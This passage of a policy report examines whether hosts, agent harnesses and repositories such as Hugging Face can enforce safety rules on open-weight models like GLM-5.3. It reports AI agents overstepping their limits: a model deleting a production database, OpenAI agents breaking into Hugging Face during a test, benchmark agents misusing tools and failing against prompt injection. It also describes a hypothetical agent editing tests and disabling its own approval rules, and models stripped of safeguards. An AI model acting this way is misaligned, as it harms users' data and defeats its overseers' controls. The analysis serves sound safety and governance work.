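Lambert gave the figure of $10,000 a day while arguing against restricting open models. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, and some people feared what would happen when an equally capable model became free to download. Lambert replied that, besides the weights, an attacker would need a good harness and a great deal of computing power. His estimate of 100 chips was based on a guess that Mythos had about eight trillion weights. Far fewer people could get that many chips than could download a file, so he expected such a model to help the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

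Lambert warned readers not to rely on the numbers, and GLM-5.3's results have since justified his caution. The model has less than a tenth as many weights as his guess for Mythos, yet it produced almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Running a model with roughly that ability turned out to cost closer to $800 a day than $10,000. Lambert had partly expected this in the same article, where he thought open models could stay fairly close to the best closed ones at narrow coding skills even while they fell behind in general.

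People can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. The model card for *GLM-5.3* lists 37 compressed versions, and noze counted over 74,000 downloads of one popular set about a week after the release. The Hugging Face user vcruz305 published copies of Flash that average 4.81 and 2.91 bits per weight, instead of the usual 8 or 16 (*GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*). The table shows how much memory the weights would need at these sizes. The rental cost assumes $100 a day per chip and just enough H200s to hold the weights and a few short conversations, except in the first row, which uses the eight-chip machine.

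| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | H200 chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 753 GB | 8 | $800 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.81 | 453 GB | 4 | $400 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.91 | 274 GB | 3 | $300 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.81 | 193 GB | 2 | $200 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.91 | 117 GB | 1 | $100 |

The cheaper rows are for compressed copies of the model, which are less accurate, usually slightly at around five bits per weight and noticeably at around three. An exploit can take hundreds of steps, and one mistake may ruin it, so compression could well impair exploit writing more than ordinary conversation. Running ExploitBench on the compressed copies would test how far hardware requirements protect us.

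Smaller models don't need rented chips. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka ran a 118-billion-weight model called Laguna S 2.1 on a desktop computer, using less than 80 gigabytes of memory. It "just barely" ran, and he was still waiting for independent tests of how good it was. But if small models keep improving, desktop computers may eventually run models that can do whatever GLM-5.3 can do today. Lambert's argument would then apply only to the newest and largest models.

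A bigger problem with Lambert's argument is that although expensive hardware limits who can run a large model, anyone with a payment card can use one through a host. Our shop's programmer gets a 753-billion-weight model for a dollar a job because thousands of customers share the machines. Hardware keeps the largest models away from people who want to misuse them only if the companies that own it refuse to serve those people, so the argument depends on hosts enforcing some rules.

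Cheaper chips would make it easier for criminals to leave a strict host and run models on their own hardware. Cheaper hosted access gives ordinary customers less reason to leave, but it also makes any lax host more useful to criminals.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers taking agent software built for authorised security testing and using it on real victims. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thought AI was making attacks faster, larger, more persistent and cheaper. The agency attributed the lower cost largely to this software being widely available, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

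The resellers sell access to models that other companies host. Their business suggests that many attackers would still rather pay for hosted access than run a model themselves, even when capable weights are free. This is encouraging for enforcement, because the attackers' requests pass through a host that could notice them. But reselling also shows the weakness of checking identities only at sign-up. A host has a better chance of catching a reseller by monitoring how each account is used, for instance by looking for a customer who seems to be attacking several unrelated companies in different ways at the same time.

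The NCSC's findings don't show how many of the attackers using open models ran the weights themselves and how many bought access from a host that didn't check. A strict host can't stop attackers who use their own machines, but a rule that applied to every host might stop those who depend on a lax one.

Martin's account doesn't support blaming the rise on GLM-5.3, even though its weights came out a week before September. The attackers were using well-known weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Much weaker models could probably have done the work. Attackers were also experimenting with AI before the weights were out. Axios reported in mid-August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

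### How much use passes through hosts?

No one has good figures for how much open-model use goes through hosting companies. Download counts, such as the roughly 410,000 in a month shown on GLM-5.3's model card, are a poor guide to use.

The costs above suggest that at least nine in ten users of a model as large as GLM-5.3 go through a host, since few people have hundreds of jobs a day. This is a guess, and hosts' share of the jobs could be much lower. Suppose 9,900 users have 10 jobs a day each and another 100, all large companies, have 1,000 each. If only the large companies run the model themselves, 99 per cent of users go through a host, but hosts run only about half the jobs.

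For smaller models the share is probably even lower, because many of them can run on an ordinary computer. People who download weights also seem to prefer smaller models. According to noze, GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,000 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,000 for GLM-5.3.

The share of harmful use that happens on hosted models is even harder to estimate. Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse it finds on its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that these reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since those attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

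## Can the agent harness enforce safety rules?

People who run a free model on their own machines have no host to check them, but they still need an agent harness for the model to do more than write text. The harness carries out the model's commands, such as deleting a file, so it can also block them. Unlike a host's filter, a harness often runs on the user's own computer, and the user can change its settings.

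### The parts of a harness

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight parts. The last column gives examples from the online shop's coding agent.

| Part | What it controls | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | The order of the steps and when to stop | The agent finds the bug, edits the code, runs the tests and stops when they pass |
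| Context and memory | What the model can read, and what it keeps between sessions | The payment function, the latest test results and yesterday's notes |
| Tools | The actions on offer | File search, an editor, a command line and a database program |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | "Never touch the live database" |
| Sandbox | The files, networks and programs that the agent's commands can reach | A copy of the code, with no connection to the live database |
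| Permissions | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are forbidden | Reading is automatic, but deleting needs approval |
| Verification and observability | Checks on the result and records of the work | The test suite and a log of every command |
| Runtime | Retries, time limits and saved progress | The agent stops after an hour |

The model receives the standing safety instruction about the live database as text, along with the rest of the conversation, and nothing forces the model to follow it. The sandbox and the permissions work regardless of what the model writes, so they provide most of the enforcement.

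The sandbox and the permission rules can fail separately. An agent that can reach only the shop's project folder could still delete everything in it if its permissions allowed that, even with the sandbox working perfectly. A strict approval rule can't stop a program that has already escaped the sandbox, because that program no longer submits its actions for approval. A company that advertises a "security layer" for its agent may have only one of the two.

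### How a harness handles a deletion

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to remove some duplicate test orders, and the model writes a command that would delete the entire order table from the shop's live database. Something similar may have happened in July 2026. Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the OpenAI model wiped a production database without a confirmation prompt.

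A harness with all its controls switched on would first check the command against a list of rules. Microsoft's free Agent Governance Toolkit does this. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives example rules for an agent. The agent can't write anything, can make at most 100 calls a minute, and needs two people to approve, within 30 minutes, any action whose name starts with "delete". The toolkit also has a classifier that tries to recognise destructive actions however the model words them. Checking the rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, according to Microsoft (2026), so speed is no reason to switch the check off.

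The command then waits for the two approvers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to show approvers what will change and where, not just the name of a familiar tool. People will approve "Run database command?" much more readily than "Delete all 48,000 orders from the live shop?" If each approver misses a bad deletion one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both may trust the same vague description or be in a hurry. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists unsafe approvals under time pressure among the risks the toolkit doesn't remove.

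If both people approve the deletion, the command runs inside the sandbox. The sandbox has no connection to the live database, so the command fails and the shop keeps its orders. This only works if someone has turned the sandbox on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that sandboxing is optional in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Since most people keep the default settings, many who would want a sandbox probably don't have one.

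Last, the harness logs the attempt. The toolkit's log records what the agent tried to do and whether the rules allowed it, but Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the log doesn't record whether the action worked. The shop could look up who approved the deletion, but would have to check the database to find out whether the orders were still there.

Checking one action at a time also misses harm that takes several actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's database and post messages in its chat system. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel without breaking any rule. Microsoft is working on rules that cover whole sequences of actions.

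### Why the checks should run outside the agent

The toolkit can run inside the agent's own process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from other programs. There it hooks into the software the agent uses to call tools, which makes it easy to install. But the checks may no longer apply if a mistake or a hidden instruction leads the agent to alter its own software or start another program that doesn't use the toolkit.

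Coding agents alter their own software, and some now write parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to make it accept unfinished work, then lets a new tool write files, then turns off the approval rule for that tool. None of these changes looks alarming by itself, but by the end the agent has more power and weaker checks.

The chip maker Nvidia designed a free program called OpenShell to prevent this. It runs the agent in a sandbox and keeps the rules in a separate process, which checks each file the agent opens, each address it contacts and each program it runs. Nvidia contrasts this with "guardrails living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding". An agent that runs into a limit can propose a new rule, but a person has to approve it. OpenShell controls the agent's environment, so Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source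 harness OpenCode can run in it without changes.

The two products also differ when nobody has written any rules. OpenShell blocks whatever the rules don't allow. Microsoft's toolkit does the same in strict mode. Otherwise, it allows everything if no rules are loaded, and its dashboard may still describe the agent as "governed". The toolkit can also run in a separate container beside the agent, which removes some of the weakness of sharing a process. Even then, it can check only the actions that reach it, and Microsoft recommends adding operating-system and network limits underneath.

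Nvidia's announcement reports no tests of OpenShell, and a separate process can have flaws too. Still, enforcing rules in a separate process is a sound principle that operating systems have relied on for decades. OpenShell protects the computer's owner from the agent. The owner still writes the rules, approves changes to them and can run the agent without OpenShell, so a criminal group that rents its own machines would have no reason to install it.

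### Do harnesses make agents safer?

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit-Bench, a test that measures how often agents overstep their limits while doing ordinary work. It has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Every request is harmless, but the agent could complete it by using a tool it shouldn't, opening the wrong customer's record or passing private information to another agent. The researchers recorded each run and checked it against rules that the agents had not seen.

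Seven models ran in OpenClaw, and three of them also ran in their own developers' harnesses. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Kept to its limits in OpenClaw | Kept to its limits in the developer's harness | Completed the work in OpenClaw | Completed the work in the developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
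| ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

All three models got more done in their developers' harnesses. The Claude models also kept to their limits better there, but ChatGPT-5.4 was much worse at this in Codex. The researchers attribute this to its taking many more actions. A harness can therefore make an agent both more useful and less safe.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness limits how safely a company can deploy an agent. Judging by their figures, the model appears to matter at least as much. In the OpenClaw harness, scores for keeping to limits ranged from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 0.59, higher than any of the Claude or ChatGPT models in either harness.

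The overall score multiplies how well an agent kept to its limits by a weighted average that mostly reflects how much work it completed, so finishing more tasks can't fully make up for breaking rules. The best overall score was 0.41, for Gemini in OpenClaw. Agents usually picked a sensible tool and then used it on the wrong file or record. A rule that only lists forbidden tools can't easily prevent this. Agents also handled prompt injection badly, scoring between 0.17 and 0.24 for stability in all ten combinations of model and harness.

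The researchers applied the rules after each run, so the study measures how often agents overstep limits, not how many violations a well-configured permission check would block. OpenShell might have stopped many of these actions if someone had written the right rules for each task.

OpenAI has reported a much larger effect. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test without the protections that OpenAI gives its products. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an evaluation created afterwards, which measures how readily a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while working on the same test. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from the public version of ChatGPT instead of OpenAI's research set-up.

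OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell from this result how much the harness contributed. It also gave no underlying rates, and a hundredfold fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would prevent far more attacks than one from 0.1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. The word "can" suggests that the drop is smaller in some cases. Gertler and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and warn against treating the figure as a general safety multiplier.

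The incident also shows how easily an operator can leave out a harness. OpenAI already had the safer set-up, but its staff ran the test without it to measure what the models could do. Someone who wants to attack a company with GLM-5.3 can leave out the safer harness just as easily.

### Would people stay with a strict harness because it works better?

A harness could still keep some of these users if the same model performed much better in it than in the alternatives. The strongest evidence comes from Endor Labs, a company that sells software security products. It gives agents coding tasks from real projects and checks whether the code works and is secure. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, reported that GPT-5.5 produced working code on 61.5 per cent of tasks in Codex and 87.2 per cent in Cursor, a commercial code editor with its own agent.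 The older GPT-5.4 had also failed in Codex on sixteen of the tasks that GPT-5.5 failed there but another combination of model and harness solved, which suggests that Codex was partly responsible.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* later revised the figures to 62.6 per cent for Codex and 84.9 per cent for Cursor. On 100 tasks, Cursor would produce working code for about 22 more than Codex. If each of those saved a programmer an hour worth $100, the total saving would be $2,200, and a programmer would accept many confirmation prompts in exchange.

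But the best harness in this test depended on the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 also did better in Cursor, scoring 72.6 per cent against 59.8 per cent in Claude Code (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*). A month later, Claude Code beat Cursor with another Anthropic model (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*). By September, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led the table with 87.2 per cent (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). Endor Labs tried each task only once per combination of model and harness, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

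In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple open-source harness. They repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26 per cent. No harness was consistently best, although the choice of harness made a large difference for particular models.

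METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reached a similar result with two closed models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Neither of the commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did significantly better than METR's own general-purpose harnesses, one of which is a simple loop.

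For someone using free model weights, the useful comparison is between a big lab's harness and a free one, each running an open model. The first three rows below are from Liu and Han's study and combine repeated runs where there were any. The last row is from *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026), which gave agents two hours to reconstruct five years of tax records from three accounting systems.

| Open-weight model | Test | Claude Code | OpenCode |
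|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Hard programming tasks | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Other programming tasks | 78% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Other programming tasks | 83% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tax records | 0 out of 1 | 0.54 out of 1 |

Claude Code was clearly better only with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a long answer was cut off, which is fairly easy to fix. In the tax test, Claude Code and Codex both scored zero with the DeepSeek model, although Claude Code scored full marks with Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. This was one kind of task, but it shows that a harness designed around its maker's models may fail badly with someone else's.

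The small gap with GLM-5.3-Flash could easily be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, mainly because Claude Code sends much more text with every step. A user who switched to OpenCode to avoid Claude Code's safety checks would also have paid about two-thirds less per solved task.

Z.ai advertises that its own harness, ZCode, scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both run the same Z.ai model. Liu and Han cite earlier research in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up differed by up to six points, so the 2.4-point gap may largely reflect variation between runs. By testing its model inside Claude Code, Z.ai also confirmed that Claude Code doesn't need Anthropic's models.

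Agent harnesses can also run models from other companies. *Skill Roulette* (2026) used OpenRouter to run Claude Code with an OpenAI model and Codex with an Anthropic one. Some open models may work best this way. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), a test of patent work, Kimi K3 got its highest score in Claude Code, and GLM-5.3 got its highest in Codex. A person who wants Claude Code's features can therefore use them with an open model, without sending any requests to Anthropic's model.

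If the makers of Claude Code and Cursor added strict checks that users couldn't turn off, people could move to open harnesses such as OpenCode, OpenClaw or Goose, whose code anyone can read and edit. Replacing a harness is far easier than replacing a phone system or a model. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, yet across Liu and Han's seven models it did about as well as Claude Code on the hard tasks. A competent programmer could switch in a few hours, which is the switching cost in the earlier inequality.

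### The January 2026 login dispute

Anthropic did stop people from using Claude subscriptions in other companies' harnesses. It sells access to Claude by the token and through monthly subscriptions, which are much cheaper for heavy users. Some subscribers had been using their logins in OpenCode and other independent harnesses, but in January 2026 Anthropic's servers began rejecting subscription logins from those harnesses. People could still use Claude in OpenCode if they paid by the token.

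The dispute was about what a subscription covers and had little to do with safety. But a company could enforce a safety rule the same way, such as by accepting requests only from harnesses that ask for confirmation before deleting data. Anthropic enforced its rule on its own servers, without relying on Claude Code. This worked because Claude runs on those servers, so every request has to go there whichever harness sends it.

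Z.ai could make the same rule for its own coding subscription, but an OpenCode user who objected could keep using OpenCode with GLM-5.3 by switching to another host or downloading the weights.

### Filters that anyone can add

An operator can also add a filter model, as hosts can. In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in versions of about 20 and 120 billion weights. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the filter reads it together with a message to decide whether the message complies. The shop could write a policy against sending customer data to unknown addresses and change it the next day without retraining the filter. Meta's Llama Guard is another free filter, trained to recognise set categories of harmful content.

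Filters and permission checks catch different problems. Microsoft's toolkit can block a forbidden action but can't detect hidden instructions in a document, so Microsoft recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard as a separate layer. A filter may detect the instruction in the payments library's documentation before the agent acts on it. If it doesn't, a permission check may still stop the agent from sending the customer list.

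A filter's judgement will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI distinguishes such advisory checks from enforced ones, like a fixed limit on payments, and says that companies shouldn't rely on advisory checks alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. Filters also cost money, because a second model must process much of the first one's input and output. An online shop may find that worthwhile, but a criminal has no use for a filter, except perhaps to check whether a stricter company would flag the same text.

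### When one person controls another's harness

So far the person who runs the harness has also been the person it restrains, but in a company these are often different people. The shop's owner may want to require approval for every deletion, while the programmer finds the approval prompts tedious and would turn them off.

The owner can enforce the rule by controlling the programmer's computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced sandboxing for agents in Windows. IT departments will be able to apply it to a particular agent through Entra and Intune, Microsoft's systems for managing staff accounts and devices. If the IT department applied these limits to every agent on the machine, a programmer without administrator rights couldn't get around them by editing the harness or installing another one.

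This harness control binds someone who doesn't want it, and it works equally well with an open model. But it works because the employer owns the laptop and the accounts. At home, the programmer can run GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode with no limits. The employer only needs to keep its code and customer data off the programmer's own computer, which is easier than controlling what software people run at home.

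A company that runs a harness on its own servers and sells access to it has similar power over its customers, who can't edit the software to remove its checks. But they can leave, just as they can leave a host. Moonshot also has little influence over such companies, which its Kimi K3 licence seems to exempt from needing an agreement.

Employees can also leave a controlled harness, and OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push them towards less governed tools. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and each request takes two minutes, the programmer loses an hour. If the agent had to ask only about deletions and payments, it might make two requests a day, which would take four minutes. The programmer would probably read those two requests more carefully and have much less reason to copy the shop's code onto a personal laptop and work there.

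## Can the sites that distribute weights enforce safety rules?

People must download GLM-5.3's weights before they can run it in a harness they choose, and most do so from Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site offered 3,273,389 public models on 26 November 2026. A repository therefore deals with the self-hosting users whom no host can check, but it can monitor only the download, not what they do with the model afterwards.

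### What a repository can do

A repository can make people log in and accept conditions before they download a model. The login leaves a record that may help investigators. Conditions that users have clicked to accept are also easier to enforce, since American courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they may never have seen. But of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only 106 referred to a list of forbidden uses, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. About 61 per cent of the 500 had permissive licences, which leave almost no legal scope for such a list.

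A repository can also label models and decide how easy they are to find. Hugging Face has a tag for sensitive material that puts a warning screen in front of a model's page. Visitors can click past it or turn off all such warnings in their settings, according to the site's documentation. Labels can also help people who want a model without safeguards, because they can search for the tag that identifies one. Leaving these models out of search results would slow down people who are browsing, but not people who already have a link.

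Scanning files for malicious code mainly protects the person downloading them. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* describes a fake model, supposedly from the genetic testing company 23andMe, that hid a program for stealing passwords and was downloaded thousands of times before anyone noticed. Hugging Face now shows users the results of a security scan before they download a model, but the scans still miss some malware. In November 2026 an independent researcher checked every public model on the site and found five that carried malware. They had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

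The same scan would find nothing wrong with a model that writes ransomware on request, because the model contains only numbers, not ransomware. Someone has to run it to find out what it will do. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at just over 2.9 million in July. The site has been adding roughly 2,500 a day. Testing each new model for ten minutes would take 52 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, and ten minutes isn't long enough to test a large model properly.

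Hugging Face mostly acts after a model is uploaded. Its policy lets it remove content and suspend accounts, and it relies partly on users to report problems. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a comment sends it to the company's moderators, but reporting a model from its page opens a public discussion. A woman who finds a model for making nude pictures of her may well not want to discuss it publicly.

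### Why removal doesn't reach existing copies

If Hugging Face deletes a model, nobody can download it from that page, but anyone who already has the files can still run them, change them or upload them under another name. When Faisal wrote about the five models with malware, a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama.

Even very large models are easy to copy. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the 750 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 would take about 17 hours to download. A rented machine in a data centre might have a connection a hundred times faster and finish in ten minutes. Anyone who can afford to run the model can therefore transfer it without much trouble.

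Removing a model's weights from a site does the most good in the first hours after upload, before many people have copied them. After that, it mainly affects people who don't know where else to find them.

### How Hugging Face treats models without safeguards

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, about 0.2 per cent of the models on the site. We can't tell from this figure how many are dangerous, because uploaders choose the tags themselves and very few models of any kind are as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

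Hugging Face's policy doesn't ban these models as such. It forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", in the wording ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* recorded in May. It also forbids content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers every question will write malicious code if asked, but its maker can say they didn't design it for that.

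In early October Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that was labelled in its name as being for offensive cyber operations. In November another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still on the site, without that label in its name. Users had to accept conditions to download the files, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another developer's version also remained, although according to its page it was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

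If the name made the difference, uploaders can easily get around the rule, because renaming a model takes seconds and leaves it just as dangerous. Banning names that advertise a harmful purpose still has some value, because a criminal without much skill may not otherwise know which of three million models to choose.

Hugging Face could instead judge models by what they do, such as by refusing to host any model that writes working exploits and rarely declines harmful requests. But the original GLM-5.3 might fail that test too. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time. Stokel-Walker reports that with the safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request. If the two results are comparable, removing the safeguards increases compliance by at most 36 percentage points for someone who knows those techniques, and by rather more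 for someone who doesn't. A rule strict enough to exclude the altered copies could therefore also exclude the original, one of the most capable open models of the year.

### Are there good reasons to distribute them?

The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the dispute, reports that he also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have measured what people do with these models.

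Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks. Hugging Face had to use one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release, so the episode is a better argument for models that refuse less than for models that never refuse.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering unrestricted models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risk, particularly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid some of the foundations for these altered models, told Stokel-Walker that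 he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to study ways to customise a model while keeping some of its safeguards.

Woodward's distinction matters most for smaller models. A criminal group that downloads an altered GLM-5.3 avoids some skilled work but still needs hardware that costs about $800 a day, while someone who downloads an altered model small enough to run on a gaming computer has no further costs.

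### The longer record with image models

Image models are much smaller than GLM-5.3, and repositories have dealt with their misuse for longer. Many of the files involved are small add-ons that adjust an image model to produce one person's likeness.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, allowed add-ons for generating images of real people until May 2025, when it banned them under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July. Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people, which might have innocent uses.

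This is the clearest case of displacement between repositories, though no one has published how often the files were downloaded before and after the move. When Reddit closed a community, each member had to decide whether to go somewhere else, but a few people can copy a whole collection of models to a new site, and everyone else only has to find it.

Hugging Face was slow to act on the copies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that they were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the company had removed some of the tools but still hosted many others. One user had more than a dozen for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress and a senior judge. All of them broke Hugging Face's policy.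 Most of the accounts that Transformer had identified in 2025 still existed, although Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their content.

Hugging Face could have found these tools with a text search, because their filenames showed what they were for. It therefore can't blame its failure to find them on the difficulty of judging a model's purpose.

However, searching for names will probably become less useful. An add-on for generating images of a celebrity needs a collection of pictures and someone willing to train it, while newer editing models can alter a single photograph of anyone. These general photo editors don't have a victim's name in their titles, and they have many legitimate users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, describes nudification spreading from celebrities to ordinary people through open-source tools.

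### When the repository also runs the model

Hugging Face lets users publish demos, called Spaces, which anyone can try in a browser. Many of them run on Hugging Face's own computers, so Hugging Face is acting as a host and could check every request.

Bouchaud and Semenzin of the research group AI Forensics examined the most popular demos in June 2026. They used a language model to read the code of the demos that produced images or video. Of these, only 3 per cent checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request. The researchers then asked the nine models behind the leading image-editing demos to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so without any attempt to trick them.

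To find out what people wanted from such demos, the researchers published some of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of the sexual ones, or about 61 per cent of the total, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. About 53 requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent involved someone recognisable.

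The researchers consider the 73 per cent a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the demos for adult use. The figure could also be too high. To protect privacy, they kept no account data, so a few people who reworded their request after each error may account for much of the total. The result is still the best evidence that services without checks attract a large share of harmful use, as the invented figures about hosts illustrated earlier. OpenAI and Google try to block these requests, while people who want an ordinary background removed can use many other services.

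Filtering the demos would be more effective than deleting weights, because someone who uses a free demo in a browser often lacks the skill or the hardware to run the model. But that person could use a nudification website instead. For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) tested ten of these websites with an AI-generated photograph, and six produced a nude picture for free. At least two sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Deleting weights from a repository wouldn't affect a website that already has a copy.

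The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards (legal text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A public photo editor with no filter seems to fit the second description. On the first day, the European Commission sent questions only to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). It sent none to Hugging Face, although it had said in July that it was examining the AI Forensics findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

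### Would Nvidia moderate the site differently?

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and that users could choose any cloud company, host or chip. He wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention moderation.

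Nvidia earns money when people run models, and an altered GLM-5.3 needs as many chips as the original. Nvidia therefore has a reason, though a weak one, to leave altered models alone. They make up about 0.2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, so deleting them all would hardly affect Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia will probably worry more about removing too much from Hugging Face than too little, because it has more to lose from annoying legitimate developers. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, thinks Nvidia wants to see which models people download so that it can design chips for them. If strict rules drove developers to another repository, Nvidia would lose that information.

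Fines could push it the other way. The maximum fine under the EU ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Hugging Face's revenue was running at about $100 million a year in June, so its maximum would be €35 million. If regulators based the fine on Nvidia's revenue instead, which is more than $200 billion a year, the maximum would be over $14 billion, more than Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

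Nvidia would also be judging its competitors' work. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, more than anyone else, and the site's policy gives moderators a lot of discretion. Hugging Face has faced questions about even-handedness before. 404 Media published *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. If Hugging Face published a standard test and ran it on everyone's models, including Nvidia's, outsiders could spot favouritism more easily.

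Such a test needn't cost much. At the rental price given earlier, an hour on eight H200 chips costs about $33, so testing each of the 6,500 altered models for an hour would cost roughly $217,000. Most of the models are small enough that testing them would cost far less.

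## Can suppliers of computing power and outside services enforce safety rules?

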